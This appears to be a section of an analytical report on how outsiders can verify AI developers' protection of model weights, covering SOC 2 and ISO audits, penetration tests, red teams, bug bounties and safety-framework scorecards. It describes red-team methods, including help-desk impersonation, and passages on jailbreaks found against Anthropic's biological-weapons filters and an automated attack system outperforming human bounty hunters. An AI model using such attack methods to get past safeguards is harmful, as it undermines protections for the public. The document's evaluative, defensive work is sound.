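A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. METR's report is Type 1 and covers August 1, 2025. Its auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but gave no opinion on whether they did.

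"Suitably designed" means suitable for the promises the organization has made. METR's rule is to cancel a departing employee's access within three days, which may be fine for a nonprofit with about 30 staff. At an AI developer that caps outgoing data at 100 MB per second, three days is long enough to copy 26 TB. The AICPA's criteria don't set a number of days, so a reader who knows only that the design passed can't tell what limit the organization chose.

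### What the auditor tests

OneTrust's report is Type 2 and covers May 2025 to April 2026. The auditing firm, Schellman, questioned staff, watched procedures and inspected records. Some of its tests showed little more than that a document existed. To test the whistleblower policy, for example, Schellman inspected the policy and the reporting channel on the company's website. That doesn't show whether anyone had used the channel or what happened if they did.

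Schellman couldn't fully test OneTrust's rule that new employees must pass a background check, because OneTrust's records showed no new hires during the year. A security analyst told the auditors that the checks were required. Schellman entered "No exceptions noted" for that conversation, then explained in the next row that it had not tested whether the control worked. Someone who skimmed the results would probably think the control had passed.

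Auditors usually examine a sample of records, which detects frequent failures better than rare ones. Suppose a developer's staff opened the weights 10,000 times in a year and skipped the required second approval 100 times. An auditor who checks 25 records at random has a 22 percent chance of finding any of the 100 (1 − 0.99²⁵). If staff had skipped the approval one time in five, the auditor would almost certainly notice. If they had skipped it just once, and a thief had used that occasion, the auditor would have a 0.25 percent chance of finding it.

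A larger sample wouldn't help the auditor detect an approver who agrees to everything without reading, because that approver leaves the same record as a careful one. The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from. Schellman asked for lists generated by OneTrust's systems "whenever possible" and did some checks on their accuracy. But a developer's forgotten server with a copy of the weights probably won't be on any list the auditor samples from.

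When a test finds a failure, the auditor records it next to the control. The overall opinion can still be favorable, because the auditor judges whether the failures were serious enough to matter for the whole system. Schellman warns that individual deviations "are not necessarily weaknesses in the total system of controls". That is sensible when an employee signed the handbook a week late, but less reassuring when an engineer kept access to the weights after resigning. Only someone with the full table can tell which happened.

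### Reasonable and limited assurance

Both auditors promised "reasonable assurance", an accounting term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. It requires an auditor to gather enough evidence to state positively that, for example, the controls operated effectively. Limited assurance requires less work, often mainly interviews and a review of documents, and the auditor states only that they found nothing to suggest the company's claim was wrong.

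The difference between reasonable and limited assurance could be large for a claim such as "every access to the weights needs two people". An auditor giving reasonable assurance would want to inspect the software that enforces the rule and sample the access records. For limited assurance, interviewing the head of security and looking at the policy might be enough, so a company whose engineers routinely bypassed the rule could pass. That company and one that had passed the stricter audit could both advertise "independent assurance".

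Reasonable assurance is only as useful as the claim it supports. An auditor can be very confident that employees signed a handbook, but customers still won't know whether those employees can copy the model weights.

### ISO 27001 and the Google certificate

ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, the routine an organization uses to identify its risks, choose controls, check them and correct mistakes. Its annex lists 93 controls. The organization records which of them it uses, and justifies leaving out the rest, in a document called the statement of applicability. An outside certification body audits the system, then returns for regular "surveillance" audits until the certificate expires, normally after three years.

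Unlike a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate is short and often public, but it contains no test results. The one that EY CertifyPoint (2024) reissued to Google has six pages, most of them a list of offices and more than 100 data centers. All 93 of the standard's controls applied. EY CertifyPoint limited the scope to business customers and "selected production infrastructure", and referred readers to a Google manual for the exact boundary. Without the manual, an outsider can't tell whether the machines that train Google's AI models were covered. EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued a separate certificate for Google's advertising products. The claim that "Google is ISO 27001 certified" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part of Google.

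In the small print, EY CertifyPoint declines to give "any form of assurance" about how well Google performs against the standard, because such assessments rely on samples and have inherent limits.

Google held this certification throughout Linwei Ding's theft. EY CertifyPoint issued the certificate in May 2021, a year before Ding's first upload, and reissued it on January 25, 2024, less than four weeks after Google learned about his presentation in Beijing. The certificate may still have been accurate. The stolen documents may have been outside its scope, and an auditor looking at samples could easily have missed one engineer's uploads. But any customer who took it as evidence that Google would quickly catch a dishonest insider was mistaken.

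Anthropic's certificates didn't prevent its problem with contractors either. The company already held all four in May 2025, when its biological-weapons filters began an eleven-month period of not running on contractors' conversations. Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether an auditor examined the filter setting or the data-collection platform from which contractors obtained an API key.

### ISO 42001 and responsible AI

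ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI. The organization sets up a management system for the risks of the AI it builds or uses, and a certification body checks that the system meets the standard. This could help protect model weights if the organization has identified their theft as one of those risks, but the certificate doesn't show whether it has.

Google Cloud's customer page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". But when Google (2024) announced the certification, it told customers that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". The customer page is closer to the truth, because a certifier can find that a company has a sound process for deciding what is acceptable without agreeing with its decisions.

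Anthropic (2025) was more careful in announcing its own certificate, also from Schellman. It described the certificate as independent validation that it had a "comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. But the announcement also listed, as one element, rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended", which a hurried reader could take as a finding that they do.

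Follow-up audits are also limited in scope. AWS announced in November 2025 that it had completed its first surveillance audit under ISO 42001 "with no findings". The original certification covered four named services, so the result doesn't extend to everything AWS does with AI.

### Whether the research clusters are in scope

A developer keeps copies of its weights in the production systems that serve customers and in the research clusters where it trains new models and stores unreleased ones. The research clusters may hold the more valuable models, but customers' auditors have less reason to look there.

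Anthropic lists its certificates on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), which clears Claude for use by state agencies, gives a little more detail. According to its description of the service, all processing for Anthropic's API takes place in a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". A model has to be in that environment to answer requests, so some copies of the weights are presumably inside the audited boundary. Neither document mentions the research clusters.

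Even when an audit covers the systems that hold an AI developer's weights, it may not test the controls that protect them from theft. The auditor tests the controls that management lists, and companies choose those largely to fit their promises to customers. OneTrust's main promises were to protect customers' data, report breaches and keep the service available 99.95 percent of the time. The theft of a developer's weights alone might not break any promise of this kind. The security criteria do cover unauthorized access in general, so the list may well include two-party approval or egress limits, but only people with the full report can check.

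OpenAI publishes the clearest list of what its auditors cover. *Product compliance status* (2026) names eight business products, including the API and the coding tool Codex, and marks which of three standards each one meets. It covers two government products separately. The list omits the free version of ChatGPT and all research and training systems. This is weak evidence that the audits don't cover them, since OpenAI would have little reason to mention them in a list for customers.

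The scope of Google's certificates and reports varies by service. In a table from May 2026, Google Cloud (2026) marked "Generative AI on Vertex AI", its service for building with AI models, as covered by its ISO 27001 certificate and SOC reports, but left the column for its penetration testing report blank. Somebody may have tested the service separately, but a customer shouldn't assume that a service covered by one of these documents is covered by the others.

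xAI, the developer of Grok, gives outsiders the least. In xAI's *Security*, a page of questions and answers, it states that it is "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant" and refers customers who have signed a nondisclosure agreement to its trust center for more.

| Developer | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | Publicly stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Types 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Commercial products |
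| OpenAI | Type 2 | Yes | Not listed | Named business products |
| Google Cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Named services |
| xAI | Type 2 | Not stated | Not stated | None given |

All four developers have a SOC 2 report, so having one doesn't help a customer choose between them. A developer with weak security is about as likely to have one as a developer with strong security.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs another registry, called STAR, which has several levels. Anthropic claimed Level 2, which involves an outside audit. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) lists Grok at Level 1, a questionnaire that companies fill in about themselves. Both companies could truthfully say that they are in the registry, so that label alone doesn't show whether an outside audit took place. The registry also doesn't always show what a certificate covers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry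 Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO 42001 certificate and defines the standard, but doesn't name the systems covered.

### Why a badge tells less than the report

Many companies put the AICPA's SOC logo on their websites. The logo doesn't show whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, what the audit covered or what exceptions the auditor found. The report may also be old, because companies can use the logo for twelve months after the report's date, according to an AICPA notice in Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report on Controls Relevant to Security* (2024). For example, Insight Assurance assessed METR's controls as of a single day and signed the report on December 16, 2025, so METR may display the logo until more than 16 months after the day assessed.

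The report itself usually has a restricted readership. METR's is for its users, business partners, prospective partners and regulators, provided they know enough to understand it, and not for journalists or concerned citizens. The AICPA has a public version called a SOC 3 report, but it leaves out the individual tests and their results.

Some of this restriction is justified. METR's report names the software it uses to store passwords, manage laptops and detect intruders, which would save an attacker some work. Readers can also misunderstand an auditor's caveats. But neither reason applies to the boundary, the dates or the number of exceptions. METR published the whole report despite these risks, so a more cautious company could at least publish those three details.

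OpenAI publishes some of its audit documents on its *Trust Portal*. Its ISO 27001 certificate is public, but the latest SOC 2 report is only for customers with an account. OpenAI does disclose the dates the SOC 2 reports cover. One covered the first half of 2025 and the next covered July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap between them. A gap would have been a warning sign, since a company could use it to keep a bad few months out of both reports.

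### The allegations against Delve

Preparing for an audit takes months, and companies increasingly use software to speed it up. OneTrust's product offers ready-made policies and collects evidence automatically from other programs. METR uses a similar platform, Vanta. The software can save honest companies a lot of tedious work, but it also makes it easier to adopt a policy that nobody at the company has read.

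In 2026 an anonymous group accused one such business, the San Francisco start-up Delve, of producing unreliable reports. According to a summary quoted in the Hacker News discussion *Delve removed from Y Combinator*, two of the main allegations were that the auditor's conclusions were in place before clients had described their companies, and that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contained identical text.

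Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated" and said that no sensitive data had been exposed, according to Infinity Compliance. Delve said in an April 4 statement that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier. Hills reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer, asked Delve to leave because of a breakdown of trust, and describes the allegations as serious but still contested. Y Combinator's decision does not establish that the reports were false.

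Of the two allegations, identical text would prove less, because auditors write their opinions to a standard form. The reports on METR and OneTrust come from different audit firms, yet several of their paragraphs match almost word for word. Identical descriptions of different companies' systems, or identical test results, would be much harder to explain.

An audit report would be worthless if its conclusions were written before any evidence arrived, because a company with terrible security would receive the same opinion as one with excellent security. Customers who saw only the compliance badge couldn't tell, but those who read the full report might notice if the controls didn't fit the company or the tests mentioned systems it didn't use.

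### The case for certificates

Most thefts don't require a brilliant attacker, and certificates push companies to fix ordinary weaknesses. METR's controls include installing critical security updates within three days, reviewing everyone's access each quarter and having a second person approve every change to its software. A start-up in a hurry might do none of these unless a customer demanded a SOC 2 report. These controls would do little to stop an intelligence agency, but they should stop many attackers in RAND's lowest two classes.

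Audits also lead organizations to keep records, because an auditor can't test a control without them. METR keeps the alerts from its antivirus software for at least a year. Google didn't stop Ding in time despite its logs, but without them it might have found nothing when it followed up on the tip about him.

Auditors work under professional rules on independence, and a firm that signs careless opinions risks lawsuits, its license and its reputation. Certification bodies also have supervisors. For example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman to issue ISO certificates, and Schellman has an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality.

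That liability doesn't protect everyone. In the OneTrust report, Schellman warns that readers outside the intended groups "may not rely on this report" and gain no rights against the firm. If thieves used a stolen model to harm the public, the victims would probably be among those readers. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient.

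These arguments support treating a certificate as a minimum. A developer that sells to businesses and can't produce one deserves suspicion, as in the earlier example of 200 developers. A certificate shows that a developer can follow many of its own procedures well enough to satisfy an auditor, but the auditor generally hasn't tested the developer's security by trying to steal anything.

### Questions for a certificate holder

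A customer or regulator who may see the report should read the boundary and the table of tests before the opinion. Someone who may not can still ask the company these questions:

- Which systems that hold model weights are inside the boundary, and which are outside? The answer should cover research clusters, backups and unreleased models.
- Is the SOC 2 report Type 1 or Type 2, what dates does it cover, and is there a gap before the previous one?
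- Did the auditor test the controls on copying weights, such as two-party approval and egress limits? If so, how many records did it examine, and out of how many?
- How many exceptions did the auditor find, and did any involve access to weights?
- Which controls did the auditor leave untested because nothing happened that would have triggered them?
- Who audits the cloud companies and contractors that the report leaves out, and has the developer read those audits?
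- For ISO 27001, which of the 93 controls did the company exclude, and why?
- Who issued the certificate, and is it still valid? Schellman, for one, has a directory where anyone can look up a client's status.

A company can answer all of these questions without revealing how its defenses work. If it will answer only one, the most important is which systems the audit covered, because a flawless audit of the customer service platform is no evidence about the security of a research cluster that the auditor never examined.

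## Penetration tests, red teams and bug bounties

Someone has to try to break in to find out whether the procedures an auditor checks would stop a thief. Security firms do this for a fee, and a developer that hires one can then say that independent experts regularly attack its systems. That statement could describe a year of attempts to copy the model weights or a one-week check of the company's website.

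### Four kinds of attack test

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into agreed systems and find their weaknesses. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets rules for attack tests on banks and other financial firms, says that penetration tests give a detailed and useful picture of technical weaknesses, but often of a single system in isolation. The testers might find that a server lacks a security update without learning whether a thief could get from that server to the weights, or whether anyone would notice.

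A red team imitates a particular attacker and tries to reach a target by any route the rules allow, usually without the defenders' knowledge. At an AI developer, the obvious target is a copy of the model weights. It tests people as well as machines. For example, a member of the red team might phone the help desk, pretend to be an engineer who has lost a security key, and log in with the replacement.

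In some tests, the company gives the testers a working employee login, as if the account had been compromised, and they see what they can reach with it. This skips the slow work of breaking in and tests internal controls directly, such as two-party authorization and egress limits. The Bank of England has run CBEST, a British counterpart of TIBER-EU, since 2014. In its *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a senior official recommends simulating insiders with extensive access because defenses inside a network may be weaker than those at its edge.

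A test that uses a marketing employee's login checks different controls from one that uses the login of an engineer who maintains the servers. Anthropic's 2025 security standard treated such engineers as "sophisticated" insiders and put them out of scope, so a test designed only to check the standard could leave out the accounts most useful to a thief.

In a bug bounty, a company offers money to anyone, or to anyone it invites, who reports a security flaw. Apple paid $150,000 through its bounty for the flaw in Private Cloud Compute. A bounty can attract hundreds of people with different skills, but most see only what the public sees, and a company can't sensibly invite strangers to test whether its staff can be bribed. If nobody reports a flaw, the system may be sound, or the reward may be too small to interest skilled people.

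| Test | Starting point | Aim | Do the defenders know? | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Agreed systems | Find weaknesses | Often | Routes through other systems |
| Red team | Usually outside the company | Reach a target, such as the weights | Usually not | Routes the team had no time or permission to try |
| Compromised-account test | An employee's login | Reach the target from inside | Preferably not | Accounts with more access |
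| Bug bounty | Usually public access | Report flaws for money | They expect attempts | Whether anyone skilled looked |

### From contract to retest

SP 800-115, a 2008 guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Financial regulators also supervise the repairs. In the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, a whole test takes around 9 to 12 months, including about ten weeks of research into likely attackers and fourteen weeks for the attack and its review. A similar test of an AI developer could run like this:

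1. **Goal.** The company and the testers agree on a target. Nobody wants the real weights to leave the building, so the company creates a file of random numbers as large as the model and protects it in exactly the same way.
2. **Scope.** They list the systems the testers may attack and the ones that are off limits.
3. **Rules of engagement.** They agree on the permitted methods (phishing, perhaps, but not threats) and on who can halt the test.
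4. **Starting access.** The testers begin with nothing, or with a chosen employee's account.
5. **Attack.** Only a small control group inside the company knows about the test. The ECB requires at least twelve weeks of active testing.
6. **Findings.** The testers report what they reached and how. The defenders then compare this with what they noticed at the time.
7. **Repair.** The company gives each weakness an owner and a deadline.
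8. **Retest.** The testers repeat the successful attacks to see whether they still work.

The dummy file lets the testers finish the theft. The Bank of England sometimes has testers stop as soon as they could do damage, which is sensible when the next step would wreck a payment system. But a test that stops once the testers have permission to read the weights doesn't test the egress limit, which matters only after that point.

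Real attackers ignore the law and can spend months preparing, so both schemes let the company help testers who get stuck, for example by giving them access to its internal network. This help is called a leg-up, and the ECB requires a record of each one. Readers of a developer's disclosure need that record too, because a statement that no tester reached the weights without the developer's assistance can describe very different results. If testers reached the weights after receiving an ordinary login, the outer defenses held but the inner ones failed, and a criminal could get the same login by phishing. If they received no help and spent twelve weeks stuck outside, the company learned nothing about its inner defenses.

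Companies may skip the retest because the report is finished and the testers have moved on. Under CBEST, regulators follow the repairs for six to twelve months or longer. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) advises firms to check both that each fix is installed and that it works in practice.

### How scope produces a reassuring result

The Bank of England says a firm could manipulate a CBEST test to look better by excluding vulnerable or important systems, tipping off its security staff, altering the final report or pressuring the testers. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect any of this. An AI developer can get the same flattering result without meaning to deceive anyone.

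A developer might exclude its research clusters from a test because crashing a training run could waste weeks of work. That worry is reasonable, but the test then leaves out the developer's unreleased models. The developer may also have to exclude the machines it rents from a cloud company. Testers need permission for the systems they attack, since an unauthorized attack can be a crime, and a customer may not be able to give permission for the cloud company's equipment. A clean result would then provide no evidence about the risk Habryka raised of theft by the company that owns the data center.

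Physical attacks may fall outside a CBEST test as well, so a developer that copied the British rules might never test its defenses against the $1,000 device that reads a server's memory traffic. The ECB's rules do allow testers to break into buildings or plant equipment, with formal consent and other safeguards.

Security staff who know that a test begins on Monday will watch their alarms more closely that week. The test then shows how well they perform when alert, but a real attacker would prefer a time when they are less alert, such as a public holiday. Under CBEST, the paperwork refers to the firm by a code name, and the testers assess the security team's abilities only after the attack, because asking questions beforehand might reveal the test.

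Short tests also favor the company. Suppose a team has a 5 percent chance of reaching the weights in any week. A two-week test then has a 90 percent chance of ending without the team reaching them. That chance falls to 54 percent over twelve weeks and 7 percent over a year (0.95⁵²). RAND's OC3 attackers have several months and its OC4 attackers a year, so a two-week test is weak evidence that a company could stop either.

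Finally, the company usually chooses and pays its testers, just as it does its auditors. Financial firms do too, but their regulators limit the risk to the testers' independence. CBEST testers need accreditation, and the regulator can demand every draft of their report, which makes it harder for a firm to soften the conclusions. The Bank of England also encourages firms to change testers between tests and says regulators will ask for an explanation if they don't. When an AI developer hires testers privately, none of these safeguards applies unless the developer arranges it.

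### What a run of failed attacks proves

A company's defenses can be imperfect even if a red team makes ten separate attempts to copy the dummy file and all ten fail. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of success, all ten would still fail 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

A common way to set an upper limit is to find the success rate at which such a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time. Higher rates are then implausible at 95 percent confidence. For *n* independent attempts with no successes, the formula is:

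highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten attempts, this gives 26 percent. The last column below shows the risk at each limit if an attacker could try twenty times.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | More than 99% |
| 60 | 5% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

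These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Still, no red team will carry out 3,000 elaborate break-ins, so attack tests alone can't show that theft is nearly impossible. If the testers get the file out even once, however, they show that the company's claim to be able to stop them was false at the time of the test.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent of each other, which is rarely true. If ten phishing emails all have to pass the same filter and it stops the first, it will probably stop the rest. Attempts that always succeed or fail together count as one, and one failed attempt is consistent with a success rate as high as 95 percent. Ten attempts by different routes are therefore better evidence than sixty variations of the same attack. Automated testing makes this problem worse because a program can produce thousands of variations with little effort.

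Unlike the testers, a patient thief can study why an attempt failed, wait for a new software flaw, and return when engineers open a fast connection to distribute a new model. The testers also learn their methods from an unrepresentative group of attackers. Stubman, in *Reflections on TIBER-DK*, a security firm's blog post about the Danish version of the scheme, points out that public knowledge of an attacker's methods mostly comes from break-ins that someone detected. A red team that faithfully copies those methods is therefore mostly imitating attacks that were caught.

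The Bank of England partly makes up for a test's limited time and budget by asking the testers what else they could have achieved with more of both. Their answer is only an opinion, but it is about what a patient attacker could do, which a count of failed attempts can't show. If a developer published only one sentence from its testers' report, that answer would be a good choice.

### Why findings and repairs are better evidence than a clean report

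The regulators identified 469 successful "tactics" in the 13 CBEST tests covered by the Bank of England report, an average of 36 per test. A tactic is one stage of an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one computer to another, not a complete break-in. But the firms tested were important financial institutions that regulators supervise closely. If testers make that much progress against them, an AI developer whose testers found nothing probably commissioned an easy test.

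A test report full of problems can be better evidence of effective security than a clean one, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a short test of a few systems finds nothing serious at 90 of 100 developers with effective security and at 70 of 100 without it. A clean result then raises a reader's estimate that a developer's security is effective from 50 percent to only 56 percent. Now suppose that a long, realistic test finds serious weaknesses at almost every developer, and that 60 of the 100 effective developers fix them all within 30 days and pass a retest, but only 10 of the 100 ineffective ones do. Learning that a developer did so raises the estimate from 50 percent to 86 percent.

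The second result is harder for a badly run company to produce than a clean report, which may require only a small scope. The company would have to let capable people attack the right systems, accept what they found, get several teams to change their work, and let the testers try again. It would also have to do these things after a real attack.

The number of findings means little by itself, because better testers find more. Repair times are more informative, but a company can make them look better by labeling a serious weakness as minor, or by "accepting" a risk and closing the case without changing anything. A useful disclosure would include how many findings the company closed without a repair, and whether the testers or the company itself confirmed the repairs that were made.

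### What financial regulators make public

According to an unnamed official cited in Eurofi's conference summary *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires certain banks to undergo such a test every three years, and around 80 banking groups have received notice. Three years would be a long interval for an AI developer, which might replace its leading model several times between tests.

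The public sees little of what the regulators learn. Before 2023, the British authorities shared CBEST results only with participating firms, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish an annual summary without names. The weaknesses in the Bank of England report for 2025 are mostly ordinary: missing security updates, weak passwords, staff who kept login details in spreadsheets, and help desks that did little to check who was calling. Some firms were also poor at detecting data leaving their networks, and an AI developer needs that ability most to protect its weights.

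The same summary shows the limits of self-assessment. Firms rated their own handling of threat intelligence (information about likely attackers) above target in every area. These ratings and the attacks covered different subjects, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only the ratings would not have learned about the spreadsheets.

The summary doesn't include the number of attempts behind the 469 successes, so readers can't calculate a success rate. It also leaves out how many firms had their final target reached by the testers and how often the defenders noticed them. It helps banks learn from one another, but a customer can't use it to judge a particular bank.

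The European scheme is at least as confidential. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Operational Guide*, an earlier edition of the Norwegian rules, said that without the tested firm's consent the organizers would share only anonymous, combined information, and only with other members of the TIBER network. Anonymity would be harder to achieve for AI because there are so few leading developers. A summary of 13 financial firms conceals each of them fairly well, but a summary of five AI developers might let readers guess which one had a particular weakness.

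One TIBER-EU document would suit AI developers better. After a test, the authority signs an attestation that the firm followed the rules. Under the ECB's framework, it must include:

- the start and end dates, and the number of days of active attack
- the important functions in scope, and any of those that the testers didn't test
- any outside technology suppliers that took part
- whether the testers worked for the firm itself
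- whether the outside specialists met the required standards
- the documents that the authority examined

This list would show a reader whether the test was long, broad and independent, while giving a thief almost no useful information. But it doesn't include the results. The ECB describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments", so even a full attestation with results would go out of date.

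### What Anthropic discloses about tests of its weights

Anthropic's 2025 security standard anticipates "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing" by well-known experts who have won recognition in competitions. The broad scope is encouraging, but the standard doesn't specify which systems the testers must attack, how much time they must have or what result would count as a failure. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said it had also used red-team exercises to find gaps in its controls, but it gave no results for these or for its penetration tests.

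Anthropic was more open in the same report about the filters meant to stop customers from getting help with biological weapons. It said its bug bounty and other tests had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and that it had identified fixes. It also aimed to strengthen the filters within days or weeks of learning about a new jailbreak. It gave no comparable account of weaknesses in the protection of its model weights, although it planned to discover and address risks to them faster. It would need to measure how long this takes to know whether it is improving, so it may already have a figure it could publish.

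By October 2026, Anthropic was publishing numbers about the filters. It compared an automated attack system with the best entries from outside bounty hunters, taken from bounties held between April 20 and September 11. The 24 comparisons covered eight forbidden questions and three generations of filters. The system won 23 and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

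These figures are precise enough for someone with the data to check, and Anthropic set the goal in February, before it knew the outcome. But they compare one attacker with another, so they don't show how often the filters blocked attacks. The automated system could have won just as clearly against strong filters as against weak ones. The 24 comparisons also aren't independent, because a trick that gets past one generation of filters may work on the next. Anthropic judged the outcome itself, though it plans to publish more about the work.

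The speed helps Anthropic if it finds and fixes jailbreaks before anyone else does. But if criminals or governments can build something similar, they too could do in two days what used to take human experts weeks.

Anthropic could publish similar numbers about the security of its weights. An imaginary disclosure might read: "In 2026 an outside team tried four times to copy a dummy model, starting from a server engineer's account. Once, it got 3 percent of the file out before our staff stopped it. We closed that route in 12 days, and a repeat of the attack failed." This would be shorter than the 2025 report's description of the testing program and far better evidence.

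Customers of other developers should also look for results. Even if Google Cloud filled in the blank penetration testing entry in its compliance table, a customer would still need to find out what the testers attacked and what they achieved.

### What developers can publish without helping a thief

A full test report explains step by step how to break into the company and names the servers, so its technical details should stay secret. Banks remove such details even from the copies they send to the Bank of England. The Dutch central bank, in its *TIBER-NL Test Summary*, tells firms to leave out of the summary they share any detailed descriptions of their weaknesses, which are for the firm alone.

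But a firm can remove those details and still have plenty to report. The headings in DNB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Format* (2026) include the dates, the parties involved, the scope, the main observations and the planned repairs. The format also lists the attacks the firm selected separately from those the testers carried out, so a reader can see whether anyone dropped an awkward one. These summaries go to the authorities rather than the public, but an AI developer could use a similar outline and publish:

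- the number of attack tests in the past year, and the days of active attack in each
- the percentage of systems holding weights that were in scope, with separate figures for research clusters and cloud companies' machines
- the kind of attacker, the starting access and any leg-ups
- whether the defenders knew about the test
- who chose the testers, and whether the same firm did the previous test
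- whether the testers gained access to the weights, and what percentage of a dummy file they got out
- the number of serious findings, the median repair time, and how many were still open after 90 days
- how many repairs the testers confirmed

Publishing some of these can help attackers. If a company announces that it took three days to notice the testers, a thief learns roughly how long a theft can last. The percentage of the file that the testers copied out is safer to publish and more useful to readers, because it combines the speed of the copying with the speed of the response. As with any weakness, a company should describe a successful attack only after the testers have confirmed the repair.

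A better objection to publication is that it could make the tests worse. DNB and Bundesbank's *TIBER Short Read* describes a TIBER test as a learning experience that nobody can pass or fail. This gives banks less reason to fear a demanding tester. If customers and journalists compared AI developers by the number of serious findings, the developers would have good reason to hire lenient testers and exclude their weakest systems from the tests.

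Publishing the scope with the results reduces that temptation, because readers can see when a test was easy. Having someone other than the developer choose the scope would help more. In CBEST, the regulator decides which of a bank's services the test must cover, and the bank has to justify its choice of systems within them. An AI developer could give that role to an outside body without publishing anything extra.

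The developer would also have to report every test, not just the ones that went well. Each January, it could promise to publish the results of all the tests it commissions that year, without saying when they will take place. The tests would still surprise the security staff, and readers would know in December if a result was missing.

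## Reviews by outsiders, from public documents and with inside access

Even if a developer published every test result, most customers and officials couldn't tell how much the results meant. Outside reviewers can interpret the evidence for them. Reviewers who use only public documents can show readers all their evidence and reasoning, but they depend on what the company chose to publish. Those with inside access learn more, but readers have to take more of their conclusions on trust.

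### How SaferAI turns policies into percentages

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, with 0 for no mention and 100 for an exemplary passage. Weighted averages of these scores give a score in each of four areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four.

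Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent in these areas. Its average of 34 percent was the highest overall score, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored only 54 percent, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard.

One criterion, "containment measures", covers the steps a company promises to take against theft of its models. Anthropic scored 40 percent on it. The raters read Version 2.2 of its policy, which has the footnote on sophisticated insiders, and found detailed measures for the company's lower standard, ASL-2, but only broad outcomes for ASL-3. Anthropic scored 25 percent for proof that its measures would be strong enough, because it tested them but didn't show in advance that they would suffice. It also scored 25 percent for outside verification, because it expected independent audits but didn't require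 them.

The published scores for Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft are consistent with a formula that gives 60 percent of the weight to how precisely a company defines its measures, and 40 percent to the better of its two scores for proof and outside verification. For Anthropic, that would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40. If this is the formula, a company with a perfect score for precision and zero for both proof and outside verification would score 60, which is 20 points more than Anthropic.

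Amazon scored highest on this criterion, with 74 percent. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names the exact encryption standards the company uses. Such details deserve some credit because an auditor could check them, but encrypting a file on a disk doesn't stop an engineer whose job gives them access to the decrypted weights. xAI scored 0 because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", which a company could say whether its security was excellent or almost nonexistent.

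The overall scores hide even this difference. Amazon came first on containment and xAI joint last, but they scored 18 and 16 percent overall because security is a small part of the total. The overall figure is therefore not useful for judging protection against weight theft.

### Why scorecards disagree, and what they measure

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, also ranked Google DeepMind higher. The rankings differ mainly because the other two scorecards cover more than frameworks. Between them, they assess safety research and the reports that accompany new models, and the index alone has 33 indicators in six areas. SaferAI counted only what a company promised in its framework,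 and marked the company down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

A broader scorecard is better for judging a company's general attitude to safety, but not necessarily the security of its weights, because a developer can improve its grade with a good research paper unrelated to theft.

Raters can also have ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. G42 then came third overall and got the top mark, 90 percent, for stating how secure its models should be. Stelling and colleagues disclosed the connection and published the reasoning behind each score, so readers can check whether G42 deserved its marks.

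They also acknowledge that they assessed only whether a framework contains a promise, not whether the promise is good or whether the company keeps it. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests) although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Companies can also replace their promises. Anthropic replaced Version 2.2 in February 2026, so its 34 percent figure describes a policy that no longer applies.

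A developer with weak security could therefore raise its score by improving how its documents are written, and one with strong security could score badly because it publishes little. The scores are more useful for tracking promises over time. If a company quietly replaces "we will" with "we may", its score should fall, while someone who reads only the new version would miss the change. The scores also make it harder for a company to call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it.

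### The four assurance levels

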